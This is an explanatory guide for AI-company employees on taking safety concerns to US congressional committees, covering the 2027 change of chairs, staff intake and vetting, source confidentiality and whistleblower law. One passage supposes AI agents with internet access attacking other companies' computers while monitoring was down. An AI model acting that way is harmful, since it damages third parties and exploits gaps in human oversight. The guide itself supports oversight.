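- Senate Judiciary: Sheldon Whitehouse replaces Chuck Grassley
- Senate Commerce: Maria Cantwell replaces Ted Cruz
- House Oversight: Robert Garcia replaces James Comer
- House Science: Zoe Lofgren replaces Brian Babin
- House Armed Services: Adam Smith replaces Mike Rogers

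Elizabeth Warren is the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, Frank Pallone on House Energy and Commerce, and Jim Himes on House Intelligence. After Huang's hearing, Warren argued that his conduct showed why Congress had to regulate the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The change matters most for people who have already gone to Democrats, whose chairs will gain the power to issue subpoenas. According to the law firm K&L Gates, cited by The Rio Times, the chairs of House Oversight and House Judiciary need only consult the senior minority member to issue one. A strong disclosure that led to no action in 2026 may therefore be worth raising again.

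Whether a chair uses this power on AI depends on what else the chair wants to investigate. Garcia's stated plans include the Justice Department's handling of the Epstein files and the Trump family's business dealings. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about the technology investigations they intend to pursue. Nvidia dominated the entries in late November, but Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups also want to examine whether AI companies disclose safety incidents. A source with evidence on this can look up who has already promised to investigate it.

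After Republicans won the House in 2022, they took over House Oversight's main web address from Democrats, and something similar is likely at the January handover. A web form bookmarked in December could then lead to the other party's staff. Before sending anything, a source should check the names of the chair and ranking member on the page and confirm that any promise about sharing is still there.

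Pending submissions are not guaranteed to reach the new chair. Neither the House Oversight Democrats' page nor the Senate Homeland Security form covers what happens to a submission when control changes. Democratic staff who stay in their jobs can probably keep working on their own files. Republican committee staff will shrink, because the majority gets most of the staff budget, and those who leave may take their knowledge of a case with them. At Senate Homeland Security, even the Democrats will have a new leader, since Peters is retiring. House subpoenas also lapse when a Congress ends, so a new chair who wants to continue an investigation has to issue new ones.

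Anyone with a pending submission should therefore write to their contact before the handover to ask who will keep the file and whether the office wants permission to pass it on. A source who gave evidence to Republican staff and now wants the new majority to see it should be ready to submit it again.

### Proposals for an AI committee

Some senators want to avoid this confusion by creating a committee for AI. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders on 9 September 2026 for a select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular subject, and Luján followed on 24 September. Luján wanted the committee to hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the work of existing committees without replacing them. Keith notes that Luján did not specify its membership or detailed jurisdiction.

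The idea became an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. In November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado urged both candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to support a Senate select committee. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers. Schumer, who won on 1 December, had not stated a position, according to Lau and colleagues. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably be speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee.

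Committee leaders have a reason to resist a select committee on AI, since it could take jurisdiction from their own committees. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ron Wyden, who will chair Senate Finance, wanted to see the specifics, and Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the plan. Lau and colleagues also cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a House panel to protect their jurisdictions.

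A single AI committee would spare whistleblowers from guessing which committee to approach, and its staff could build up the technical knowledge to tell a serious safety failure from an ordinary bug. But its usefulness would depend on the resolution that created it. With subpoena power, it could investigate a company itself. The House, for example, gave its select committee on China a role in questioning Huang. An AI committee that only coordinated others might have to pass the best evidence on to them. As of 1 December 2026, neither chamber had agreed to create such a committee, so allegations still go to the existing ones.

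### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the caucus's 26 other founding members are Republicans.

The caucus is not a committee, so it has no jurisdiction under House rules and cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. Its founders plan to draft legislation, brief offices and respond quickly to AI incidents, according to Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026). They also want to give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute. They do not list receiving disclosures among its tasks.

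The caucus's plan for responding to incidents could be awkward for a whistleblower, because it intends to bring in AI developers, experts and officials to brief members after an incident. An employee who thinks her company is lying about an incident may not want to send evidence to a group that is about to invite the company to explain it, at least until she has agreed with a particular member on how that member's office will use the evidence.

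The same caution applies to other groups that sound like committees. House Democrats have a five-member Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, but it is a party body that develops policy. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* criticises its members for receiving campaign support from AI-linked donors. In September 2026, Pramila Jayapal, a co-chair of the Monopoly Busters Caucus, hosted a hearing on AI at which a former Meta employee and whistleblower spoke, according to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*. Such an event can bring a source publicity, but the host cannot compel the company to appear.

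The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is still useful as a list of members who care about the subject. Lofgren and Himes, the senior Democrats on House Science and House Intelligence, both belong to it. A source could mention a member's caucus membership when explaining why she chose that office, and send the evidence to the member's committee staff.

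## What do committee staff do with a submission?

Committee staff first decide whether their committee should handle a submission, and later whether it is true. No House or Senate rule appears to prescribe how they make either decision. The best public guides are GAO's 2019 study of whistleblowers and the templates the Whistleblower Ombuds wrote for House offices. Both divide the work into four stages: intake, prioritising, referral and follow-up.

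GAO developed its advice between July 2018 and May 2019. It interviewed staff from three congressional oversight committee offices, officials who handle whistleblower cases in the executive branch, and three advocacy groups. It also reviewed research published since 2008 and asked current and former congressional staff to comment on its draft. The advice therefore reflects what experienced people recommend, but GAO did not check whether offices follow it.

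The Ombuds's templates cover the private sector as well, unlike GAO's study, so they are a better guide to what might happen to a report about an AI company, although offices need not follow them. The Ombuds reserves some material for House staff, including its training manual and suggested phrases for talking to whistleblowers, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Guidance Documents & Templates* page.

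### Intake

A junior staff member is often the first to read a submission. Under the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Template Whistleblower Case Management Procedures*, front-office staff should know how to spot a possible whistleblower matter and pass it to a manager. Only staff who have taken the Ombuds' training should then work with the source.

All the congressional staff GAO interviewed said it was important to talk to whistleblowers by phone or in person, so a web form is rarely enough. Oversight committee staff said a call helps them judge whether the information is credible, how serious the problem is and what Congress could do about it. The main purpose of a written submission is therefore to persuade staff to call.

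Before asking for details, staff should warn the source about retaliation, work devices and classified material. They should also explain what the committee covers and when the source will hear back. The Ombuds leaves the response time blank for each office to fill in, so there is no standard wait.

Staff then collect the six basic facts in the Ombuds's intake chart. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Intake Checklist* adds several questions:

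- Does the person have a lawyer, and should staff talk to the lawyer instead?

- Can any colleagues back up the account?
- If the person has reported it elsewhere, is anyone investigating?
- Is the person a constituent, and have they contacted other offices?

GAO also suggests asking whether anyone is in immediate danger and whether the disclosure has implications for federal policy or calls for legislation. The question about legislation is particularly useful for AI because it gives staff a reason to keep an allegation of something dangerous but legal.

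Staff should also ask about the source's goals. An engineer who wants her job back needs something different from one who wants her company to withdraw a model, even if they report the same facts. The office and the source then agree on ground rules, including whether the source's identity will be confidential or public and how staff may use the information. For example, a source might let the committee's lawyers discuss her evidence with each other but not with another committee.

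The office should record all this in a secure tracking system, open a separate file for each source and limit access to staff who need it. GAO also recommends using the system to look for trends. If two employees of the same AI company report the same missing safeguard six months apart, an office with good records can connect the two reports, even if different staff handled them.

### Why staff should not take documents at first contact

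GAO's suggested intake questions include whether the source has any documents to submit. But the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Case Management Intake Workflow* tells staff not to accept documentary evidence at intake, to reduce the risk to the whistleblower and the office. Staff should wait until they need the evidence and have planned a secure way to receive it.

Staff cannot tell whether a file from a source contains classified material or trade secrets until they open it. The source may have broken a law or an agreement by copying it. A document can also reveal its source, because companies often log who opens a file, and a draft may have gone to only a few people. If the committee then decides the subject is outside its jurisdiction, staff and the source have taken these risks for nothing.

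The "roadmap" of documents that the Ombuds recommends instead is often almost as useful. A company will also find it harder to dispute its own copy of a record than one that arrived anonymously. But asking for the records warns the company, which can delay, send something else or claim to have found nothing. Staff who know what exists are still much more likely to notice that something is missing.

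### Prioritising

Staff at the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds first screen a case for jurisdiction and priority. If it fails, they suggest other places to go and close the file. If it passes, they look into it further and then check again whether it fits the office's priorities, and they can close it at that point too.

In its template procedures, the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds suggests that staff consider whether:

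- the matter is really about whistleblowing, or about retaliation for it
- it is within the office's jurisdiction and priorities
- it is urgent, such as a threat to national security or public health
- it shows a systemic breakdown in government or the private sector
- the person is a constituent, where that is relevant

An AI allegation could rate highly for urgency and systemic breakdown, but staff may mistake it for an ordinary engineering fault unless the source explains what could have gone wrong. For example, "The monitoring system was down for nine days" sounds more serious if the source adds that AI agents with internet access were running throughout and nobody could have seen it if they had attacked another company's computers.

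This list does not include the strength of the evidence, so staff can close a well-supported case before anyone has examined the evidence, or pursue a poorly supported one because the chair has already promised a hearing on the subject. A rejection is therefore weak evidence about whether the source was right. Screening this way is partly unavoidable, since checking an allegation takes much longer than deciding whether it is relevant.

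The chair or ranking member, not the staff, is responsible for the key decisions. If they decide not to pursue a case, staff should still tell the source and offer a list of alternatives, as GAO also advises. A source who hears nothing should not assume the committee is secretly working on the case, and can reasonably ask whether it is still open.

### Referral

GAO found that congressional offices regularly exchange whistleblower cases with the whistleblower's consent and sometimes work on them together. Staff of one Senate oversight committee, for example, worked on a disclosure with the committee responsible for the agency involved.

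Before sending a disclosure outside the office, staff should ask the source's permission. They should also ask whether another office already has it and, if so, whether they may talk to that office. Otherwise, two committees could send similar letters to an AI company in the same week, which would make it easier to guess the source.

When a committee refers a source to other bodies, it may provide only a list of phone numbers. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds generally prefers that sources contact those bodies themselves, with advice from a lawyer, which gives them more control but also more work.

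The usual options also suit federal employees better than AI company employees. GAO lists inspectors general, along with the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which deal with federal employment. An engineer working on a consumer chatbot may have no use for any of them. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds warns that even an inspector general with jurisdiction usually has no duty to investigate a disclosure or tell the source what happened. For a disclosure about a private AI company, another committee or a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission is often the better choice.

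### Testing an allegation without exposing its source

If the office keeps the case, staff need to find out whether the allegation is true. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds suggests starting with a timeline of events and a summary of the evidence, which the source can prepare alone. Staff can compare the timeline with public records, such as the model's release date, the company's safety documents and its executives' testimony. If the source says a test ended on 3 May but the company published the results on 1 May, at least one of those dates is wrong.

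Staff then look for other witnesses. GAO recommends that staff ask sources who want to hide their identity whether any colleagues would be comfortable speaking. A second witness makes the account more credible and makes it harder for the company to work out who spoke first. But staff have to check how each person knows what they report, because two engineers who both heard about a failed test from the same manager count as one witness.

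Staff can also draw on existing investigations. An inspector general may have reported on the same contract, or a regulator may have asked the company similar questions. With the source's consent, staff can also ask third parties. For example, they might ask an outside researcher whether an alleged technical failure is plausible, without naming the company.

Staff will usually have to ask the company for information eventually. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds recommends asking the source to suggest document requests and hearing questions, and to explain technical terms. This matters in AI because a company can give a literally true answer to a badly worded question. If a committee asks whether the company "tested the model for cyber risks", the company may answer yes even if it tested only an earlier version. The source would know to ask which version was tested, on what date and with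 which safeguards switched on.

A precise question can also identify the source. If only five people knew about an incident, a letter that mentions it by name narrows the company's search to those five people. Staff can hide the real question in a broader one, for example by asking about every similar incident over the past year, but a broad question is easier to answer vaguely. The source should therefore see the draft before it goes out, to correct mistakes and remove phrases that only their team uses.

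### From a letter to a subpoena

Committees get most of their information without having to compel anyone to provide it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes voluntary briefings, document requests and conversations between staff as the "unseen but predominant" parts of congressional investigations. Committees generally try these methods first because they tend to be more efficient than compelling information.

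| Step | Who can start it | Must the company or witness cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or request for a briefing | Any member | No |
| Transcribed interview | Committee staff, usually with the chair's or ranking member's approval | No, but lying can be a crime |
| Deposition | The chair, at committees with this power | Yes, if the committee uses a subpoena |
| Subpoena for documents | The committee, or its chair where the rules allow | Yes, within the committee's jurisdiction |
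| Hearing | Usually the chair | Only under a subpoena |

Staff have no fixed threshold for moving to a stronger step, but they are most likely to do so when a company ignores a deadline, avoids the question or gives an answer that conflicts with the evidence. A transcribed interview is useful when staff need one person's account rather than documents. The witness comes voluntarily and does not normally take an oath, but staff keep a full record.

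A deposition is a sworn version of the same thing. In the 2025–2026 House, the chairs of the Intelligence Committee and of every standing committee except Rules can order one after consulting the ranking member. Committee lawyers may question the witness without any member present. The Congressional Research Service notes that depositions let staff check statements that could defame or incriminate someone before anyone repeats them in public.

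Depositions are private, but both parties hear the testimony because the majority and minority get equal time for questions. A source who has dealt with only one party's staff should know this before agreeing to a deposition. The House's permanent rules give only the House Oversight Committee the power to take depositions. Other House committees will lose that power in January 2027 unless the new House grants it again.

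The Congressional Research Service lists Commerce and Homeland Security among the Senate committees that appear to have some power to take depositions. Judiciary and Banking are not on the list, although both are natural places to report an AI company.

**Who can authorise a subpoena** depends on the chamber and the committee. House rules give the power to committees and subcommittees and let them delegate it to the chair, as many do. Senate committees set their own rules, and several require the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. In recent Congresses, the chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee has needed that agreement or a vote if the ranking member objected in time, while the chair of its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations has only had to notify the ranking member.

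A subpoena must also concern a subject that the chamber has assigned to the committee. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with a man who had refused to cooperate with a House investigation of lobbying. The Court read "lobbying activities" to mean direct approaches to Congress, and he had tried only to influence public opinion. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), it overturned a contempt conviction because a committee had broken its own rules on closed hearings. An AI company resisting a subpoena will look for similar mistakes, so the question of jurisdiction at intake can matter a great deal later.

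Hearings usually work best once staff know most of the answers. A whistleblower who testifies will face questions from members of both parties, but the company has no right to cross-examine the witness. If a majority of a House committee decides that testimony may defame, degrade or incriminate someone, the committee must hear that testimony in private.

### Follow-up

The source should have a named contact who gives updates and asks about new evidence. The contact should also check for delayed retaliation, since a company may wait until publicity fades before dismissing someone. It is still worth staying in touch with a source who has changed employers, because former colleagues may now be willing to talk.

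The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds suggests that a congressional office can send the employer a letter warning that it is illegal to retaliate against a congressional witness. The letter might deter retaliation by a company that already knows who the source is. If the company does not know, it could learn from the letter that a source exists and start looking for them.

### How many submissions do committees receive?

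Nobody appears to publish how many submissions committees receive, how many they investigate or how long they take. GAO found no figures for Congress as a whole in 2019. A staff member at one office said it could receive hundreds of disclosures a year. Oversight committee staff said more disclosures arrive when an issue is prominent in the news, and that letters to agencies can encourage people to come forward. A well-publicised hearing on AI could therefore bring a committee more evidence than its staff can read.

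The Ombuds's figures on its own work measure demand for advice. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds reports that 83 percent of House offices used at least one of its services in the 118th Congress (2023–2024) and 75 percent took part in a training. Devine and colleagues report that in 2025, 67 percent used a service and 57 percent had staff who took a training. The lower figures may not reflect a fall in interest, because they cover one year rather than two, and a funding lapse closed the office for six weeks of that year.

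The 2025 figures also include a separate 83 percent, the share of offices that had any direct dealings with the Ombuds. That is roughly 400 offices, up from 224 in 2021 (Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, *2021 Annual Report*).

Almost half of House offices (225) asked the Ombuds in 2025 for help designing their intake process, and 44 percent had named a staff member as their whistleblower contact. The effect on what offices do is less clear. In the 2025 user survey, 84 percent of respondents said they had become more confident working with whistleblowers, but only 8 percent said their office had strengthened its intake process.

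These figures do not show what happens to a disclosure, so a source cannot use them to estimate how likely a committee is to act. Offices do not have to consult the Ombuds, and one difficult case may lead to several consultations. Some of the secrecy is justified, because detailed figures from a small office could help an employer identify a source. But committees could, without much risk, publish yearly totals of submissions received, referred and closed.

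### An invented submission

Several staff told the Ombuds in 2025 that they wanted to see example cases worked through from start to finish. The following case is invented.

An engineer at an AI company writes to the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Her company publicly promised to monitor its AI agents whenever they had internet access during testing. She says the monitoring was off for nine days and that the company then released the model with a document stating that monitoring had run throughout.

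**Intake.** A staff assistant opens the message. The engineer wrote in her first sentence that her company broke a public safety promise and then lied about it, so the assistant passes the message to a committee lawyer, who calls her that evening on her personal phone. If she had written only that "the oversight classifier was down on the eval cluster", the assistant might not have passed it on.

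She tells the lawyer that she was on duty for two of the nine days and has complained only to her manager. She wants the company to correct its statement and does not want anyone outside the committee to know her name. She offers to send the system logs, but the lawyer declines and asks for a list instead. She writes down the title of an incident record, the dates of the gap and the name of the team that investigated it.

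**Prioritising.** The public promise helps because the Federal Trade Commission, which the committee oversees, handles companies that mislead consumers. If the company had made the promise only in an internal policy, the lawyer would have had to present the case as evidence for a new law. If it had made the promise only to the Pentagon, she would probably have suggested that the engineer start again with the Armed Services Committee.

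The chair is preparing hearings on electricity prices, so the case sits in the tracking system for seven weeks. It is most likely to fail at this stage. Nobody has rejected it, so nobody tells the engineer to go elsewhere. She writes to ask whether the case is still open, and mentions that the chair criticised another company's safety claims in a recent speech. The lawyer uses that point to get ten minutes with the staff director, who agrees to a letter.

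**Testing.** The lawyer finds the company's statement that monitoring ran throughout. A colleague of the engineer confirms the gap, but he heard about it from her. Another colleague, who was on duty for a different part of the nine days, confirms it independently. The lawyer also asks the engineer whether a backup system could have been running. She does not know, which weakens her account, so the letter needs to ask about backups.

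In its letter, the committee asks the company to list every interruption in monitoring during tests of any model over the past year, describe any backup, and preserve the relevant records. Dozens of employees could have prompted a request this broad. The engineer reads the draft and removes the words "oversight classifier", which only her team uses.

The company might produce records of a backup that worked, in which case the engineer was honestly mistaken and the committee can drop the matter. It might also admit the gap and correct its statement. Or it might reply that its testing "met all internal standards". The lawyer knows that an incident record exists and could ask for it by title, but only five people have ever opened it, so the request could expose the engineer. She needs the engineer's consent first, and the chair's approval if the committee is going to use a subpoena. If the engineer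 says no, the committee can demand every incident record from that year instead. The company may then send 20,000 pages, and the lawyer will have to find someone who can understand them.

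## Who will learn the source's identity?

At least one congressional staff member will usually know who the source is, and nobody in Congress can guarantee that the source's employer will not find out. House rules forbid members and staff from publishing the names of many whistleblowers, but these rules may not cover an AI company employee, and the Senate appears to have no equivalent. The source could also be identified in ways that no rule covers, such as through a telling detail in a committee's letter.

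### What the House rules forbid

The House added two clauses about whistleblowers to Rule XXIII, its Code of Official Conduct, on 4 January 2021, according to the House's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. Some members of Congress had earlier threatened to expose whistleblowers who reported concerns about President Trump.

**Clause 20** forbids members, officers and employees of the House from punishing or obstructing anyone for giving truthful information to the House Ethics Committee, to two offices that handle complaints about Congress itself, or to law enforcement. It does not cover reports to other committees, so it does not protect an engineer who writes only to House Energy and Commerce. It also does not bind her employer.

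**Clause 21** protects names. Under the text in the House Ethics Committee's *Rules of the House of Representatives*, the same people may not "knowingly and willfully disclose publicly" a whistleblower's identity or personally identifiable information. There are three exceptions:

- The whistleblower has agreed in writing.
- The whistleblower has already chosen to go public.
- The chair of a committee makes the disclosure after two-thirds of its members vote that it is in the public interest.

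In the third case, the chair should warn the whistleblower before the vote if possible and explain the reasons in writing, unless a warning would jeopardise the investigation. Democrats will hold about 60 percent of House seats from January 2027, so on most committees they would need some Republican votes to name a source.

The ban covers only disclosures made "publicly" and "knowingly and willfully." It does not cover accidents, such as leaving a name in an attachment. It also may not cover a staff member who privately tells a company's lobbyist who the source is, although this could hurt the source more than a newspaper article would. An office may still publish what the source said, as long as the information does not identify them.

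Some people who work in House offices may not be bound by these two clauses. The Code defines an officer or employee as someone paid through the House's Chief Administrative Officer. It treats paid consultants as employees for certain other clauses, but not for these. A fellow paid by an outside organisation also seems to fall outside the definition. Congressional offices often use such fellows for technical subjects, so a source can reasonably ask who employs the person reading her evidence.

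The House Ethics Committee enforces the Code. Its rules allow an investigative subcommittee to look into an alleged breach and issue a formal charge. Penalties include a fine, reprimand, censure or expulsion, according to the National Whistleblower Center. But the committee has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so one party can usually block action against its own members. Clause 21 offers no compensation to a source whose identity is disclosed.

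House rules also expire with each Congress, as The Signals Network points out. Republicans kept both clauses when they took over the House in 2023, and Democrats, who introduced them, will probably keep them in January 2027.

### Does clause 21 cover an AI company employee?

Who learns the source's identity depends on what the employee reports. Clause 21 covers people who report wrongdoing under three named laws, or under any other federal law that establishes a right to make protected disclosures to Congress. The three laws mainly concern government employees, so most AI company employees must rely on another federal law that establishes this right.

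Suppose two engineers work for the same publicly traded AI company. The first tells a House committee that executives lied to shareholders about a safety test. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report shareholder fraud to Congress, so clause 21 should protect her name. The second says that the company is about to release a dangerous model, though doing so is legal. If no statute protects his report, a member could probably publish his name without breaking clause 21. He arguably needs confidentiality more than she does, because he may have no legal claim if the company fires him.

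The Whistleblower Ombuds encourages a more generous reading, telling House offices that the Code includes requirements for working with whistleblowers from both the public and private sectors. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Sample Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy* (2022) states that whether a disclosure qualifies is "a matter of law and fact", and has offices err on the side of applying clause 21. This is sensible, since staff can hardly settle a question of employment law during a first phone call. But the Ethics Committee could read the clause more strictly.

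The second engineer may get more help from the House's information security policy. According to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Information Security* (2021), the policy requires extra protection for information about an identifiable person who gave it in confidence or with restrictions on its use. The person does not need to qualify under a whistleblower statute. He should therefore write at the top of his first message that he is providing the information in confidence. But the policy governs how staff store and share information, so it protects him less than a ban on naming him would.

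Congress could close this gap without changing House rules. If it passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the final law protected reports to Congress, clause 21 would cover those reports too.

### The Senate

The Senate had no rule like clause 21 in 2022, according to The Signals Network, and it does not appear to have adopted one since. Its general secrecy rule, Rule XXIX, lets the Senate expel a senator or dismiss an employee for disclosing a committee's confidential business, but does not mention whistleblowers. It is unclear whether an unsolicited tip would count as committee business.

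A source who goes to the Senate therefore depends mostly on the promises of one office. She should ask for its ground rules in writing, especially if her contact there might leave when the new Congress convenes.

### How a name gets out

**Other offices.** Clause 21 does not stop a committee from privately giving a name to the other party or to another committee. Under the Ombuds's sample policy, staff would first get the source's written consent, negotiate what the recipient may do with the information, and let the source inspect what they plan to send. The policy exempts confidential consultations with the House's lawyers, the Ethics Committee and the Ombuds, so people in those offices could learn the source's name without her consent.

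Different confidentiality rules apply when a report is referred to an agency. The Office of Special Counsel must keep a whistleblower's identity confidential unless there is an imminent danger to public health and safety or an imminent crime, according to the *Whistleblower Protection Act Fact Sheet* (2024). Inspectors general may reveal a whistleblower's identity if an investigation makes this unavoidable. Both rules mainly cover federal employees, so an AI company employee should ask what the agency would promise her before she agrees to a referral. The exception for imminent danger could also apply to the AI disclosures that seem most urgent.

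The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Congress is not an agency under the Act, so journalists and AI companies can't use it to get a committee's files. But they can ask an agency for its copy of a disclosure. The agency may be able to withhold the name to protect someone's privacy or a confidential source, but the committee doesn't control that decision.

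Staff can reduce this risk by stating in writing, before they send a document, that Congress keeps control of it. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. CIA* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a Senate committee's report on CIA detention remained a congressional record, even though agencies had copies. The committee had made clear early on that it intended to control the report.

**Lawsuits.** A company that sues a suspected source may try to get evidence from Congress. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds warns that staff could have to testify or produce documents, although the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause generally protects communications that are part of legislative work. It also advises staff to have a source upload files to the House's Dropbox account rather than collect them from the source's account. If someone subpoenas the House account, the House's lawyers will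 hear about it and can object.

**Identifying details.** A source can be easy to recognise even if the report doesn't name them. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Maintaining Whistleblower Confidentiality* (2021) warns that when only a few people know something, "facts are their signature". Files can also contain an author's name, tracked changes or a location. The Signals Network adds that an employer may mark each person's copy of a document differently, and that a printed page may reveal which printer produced it.

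Publishing documents can also prompt other people to guess who supplied them. After Chuck Grassley released largely unredacted records about a federal investigation, The Hill wrote that they raised questions about the identities of the whistleblowers who had supplied them. Grassley criticised the newspaper for this in *Partisan Media Should Endeavor to Accurately Report on Brave Whistleblowers' Efforts*. But a company that sees its own documents on a committee's website will probably wonder who supplied them too.

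**Work devices.** Encryption protects a message in transit to Congress, but an employer who can see the sender's screen can still read it. Visiting a committee's whistleblower page on a work laptop may also leave a record. An AI company employee is safer not drafting the disclosure with her employer's chatbot, because the company may keep the conversation. A personal phone is safer than a work device, but OpenAI has reportedly checked employees' phones. For especially sensitive cases, the Ombuds suggests that congressional staff consider meeting in person or using the mail.

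### The Bove dispute

Even when a source's name is public, a disclosure can fail because the two parties do not trust each other. This happened on the Senate Judiciary Committee in the summer of 2025. President Trump had nominated Emil Bove, a senior Justice Department official and his former lawyer, to a federal appeals court. The day before Bove's confirmation hearing in June, Erez Reuveni, a former Justice Department lawyer, filed a complaint alleging that Bove had suggested at a meeting on 14 March that government lawyers could defy court orders blocking deportations.

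Grassley, who chaired the committee, said in the Congressional Record that he received the complaint the same morning as The New York Times. At the hearing, he first asked Bove about the allegations, which Bove denied under oath. Grassley's staff later interviewed four other people who had been at the meeting. According to Grassley's Congressional Record statement of 29 July, all four said nobody had given an order to ignore a court. His staff spoke to more than a dozen people in total.

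In a letter of 14 July, Senate Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) called Reuveni's allegations credible and said senators needed to hear from him under oath before they voted. Grassley refused to hold a second hearing. He argued in his reply that the meeting took place before there was any court order to follow, and that the documents contradicted some of Reuveni's claims. By then Reuveni had given further evidence to Dick Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat, as reported in NOTUS's *New Whistleblower Docs Bolster Claim Emil Bove Spoke Openly of Defying Courts*.

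The argument grew worse when a third whistleblower emerged in late July. According to *Bove's nomination not yet derailed by new complaint* (Fuchs, 2025), Grassley said he had learned of the allegations from social media and that his staff had been getting "the runaround" all weekend. He blamed Democrats' handling of the matter. In a letter to Grassley, Bove (2025) complained that Democrats had held back the whistleblower's recording for weeks. Bove had an interest in saying so, but he cited a Washington Post report that the whistleblower had shared the recording first with Cory Booker, a Democratic senator on the committee. The Senate confirmed Bove on 29 July.

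Grassley's critics thought he had put loyalty to Trump ahead of his long record of helping whistleblowers. Some Democrats and whistleblower advocates were alarmed at how he dismissed the witnesses, according to FIPA's *Grassley built a reputation for government oversight*. Grassley answered that one whistleblower's lawyers had not provided in time everything his staff requested. Raw Story's *'Chilling': Whistleblowers afraid to come forward over GOP senator's shocking reversal* drew on a New York Times report to argue that the episode would discourage other whistleblowers.

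Four consistent witnesses are significant evidence, and Grassley's staff did more checking than most disclosures probably get. But they did it in private, so outsiders could not judge how hard they had pressed the witnesses. Hearing Reuveni under oath would have been a better test. Still, if Booker did have the recording for weeks, Grassley, who controlled the hearings as chair, had good reason to resent learning about it so late.

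An AI source could have the same problem if evidence about a company reaches one party just before a vote on an AI bill. The other party may see the timing as proof of a political attack and pay little attention to the evidence. Giving both parties' staff the same material well before the vote makes that reaction less likely.

### Anonymity or confidentiality?

A confidential source tells staff her name and trusts them to keep it secret. An anonymous source does not tell them.

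| | Anonymous source | Confidential source |
|---|---|---|
| Who in Congress knows the name | Nobody, unless they work it out | Staff on the case and anyone they consult |
| Main protection | The source's own precautions | Staff promises, and sometimes clause 21 |
| If staff leak or have to testify | They have no name to reveal | They could reveal the name |
| Follow-up questions | Only if the source leaves a way to reply | Easy |
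| Credibility | Staff cannot easily check the source's job or motives | Staff can check both |
| Help against retaliation | Very little | The member can contact the employer or speak out |

Anonymity is the stronger protection against Congress's own mistakes, and it still protects the source if a new chair takes over the files. But an anonymous source loses a good deal of influence. The Signals Network warns that staff may not respond to anonymous requests. She can regain some credibility by giving staff something they can check, such as the title and date of a record that the company later produces. She can also wait to give her name until staff have shown that they are careful, since she cannot take it back afterward.

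Neither option stops an employer from identifying a source by other means. The Signals Network quotes Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, the group that represented Reuveni, as saying that the worst approach is "to remain semi-anonymous". A semi-anonymous source may already be under suspicion but have no public support. A company that knows Congress is backing the source may hesitate to retaliate, but The Signals Network cautions that it may instead retaliate more.

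If an engineer has already complained to her manager about a missing safeguard and a committee then asks the company about it, she will be an obvious suspect whether or not the committee's staff know her name. She would probably gain little by hiding her name from the staff, and she could lose the chance to correct the committee's letter before the company reads it.

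## Which laws protect an AI company employee who goes to Congress?

No single law protects everyone who reports an AI company to Congress. An employee has the best protection if she reports that a publicly traded company deceived its investors. If she reports something dangerous but legal at a private company, no federal law clearly protects her, and her protection depends largely on the state she works in. An outside researcher has very little protection in any state.

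Each law limits who can use it, what they can report and to whom, and what they can win if the employer retaliates. Some laws protect an employee who reports to a regulator but not one who reports the same thing to a senator.

### Federal laws on investor fraud

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (18 U.S.C. 1514A) is the most useful federal law because it includes "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress" among the recipients of protected reports. It covers employees of companies that have registered securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or must file regular reports with it, which mostly means companies listed on a stock exchange. It also covers employees of their subsidiaries, such as Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is listed. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the Act to employees of a listed company's contractors.

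The employee must reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, that she is reporting securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or another federal offence involving fraud against shareholders. Wire fraud can include lies to customers as well as to investors, although some courts have required a connection to shareholders.

If the company retaliates against an employee, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. She must show that her report contributed to the company's decision. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that she does not need to prove the company intended to retaliate. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can go to federal court and ask for a jury trial. She can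 win back her job, her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees.

These rights have sometimes given employees less protection in practice. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress closed that gap in 2010. But courts have mostly refused to apply these protections to people who work abroad, so an engineer in the London office of an American company probably cannot rely on them.

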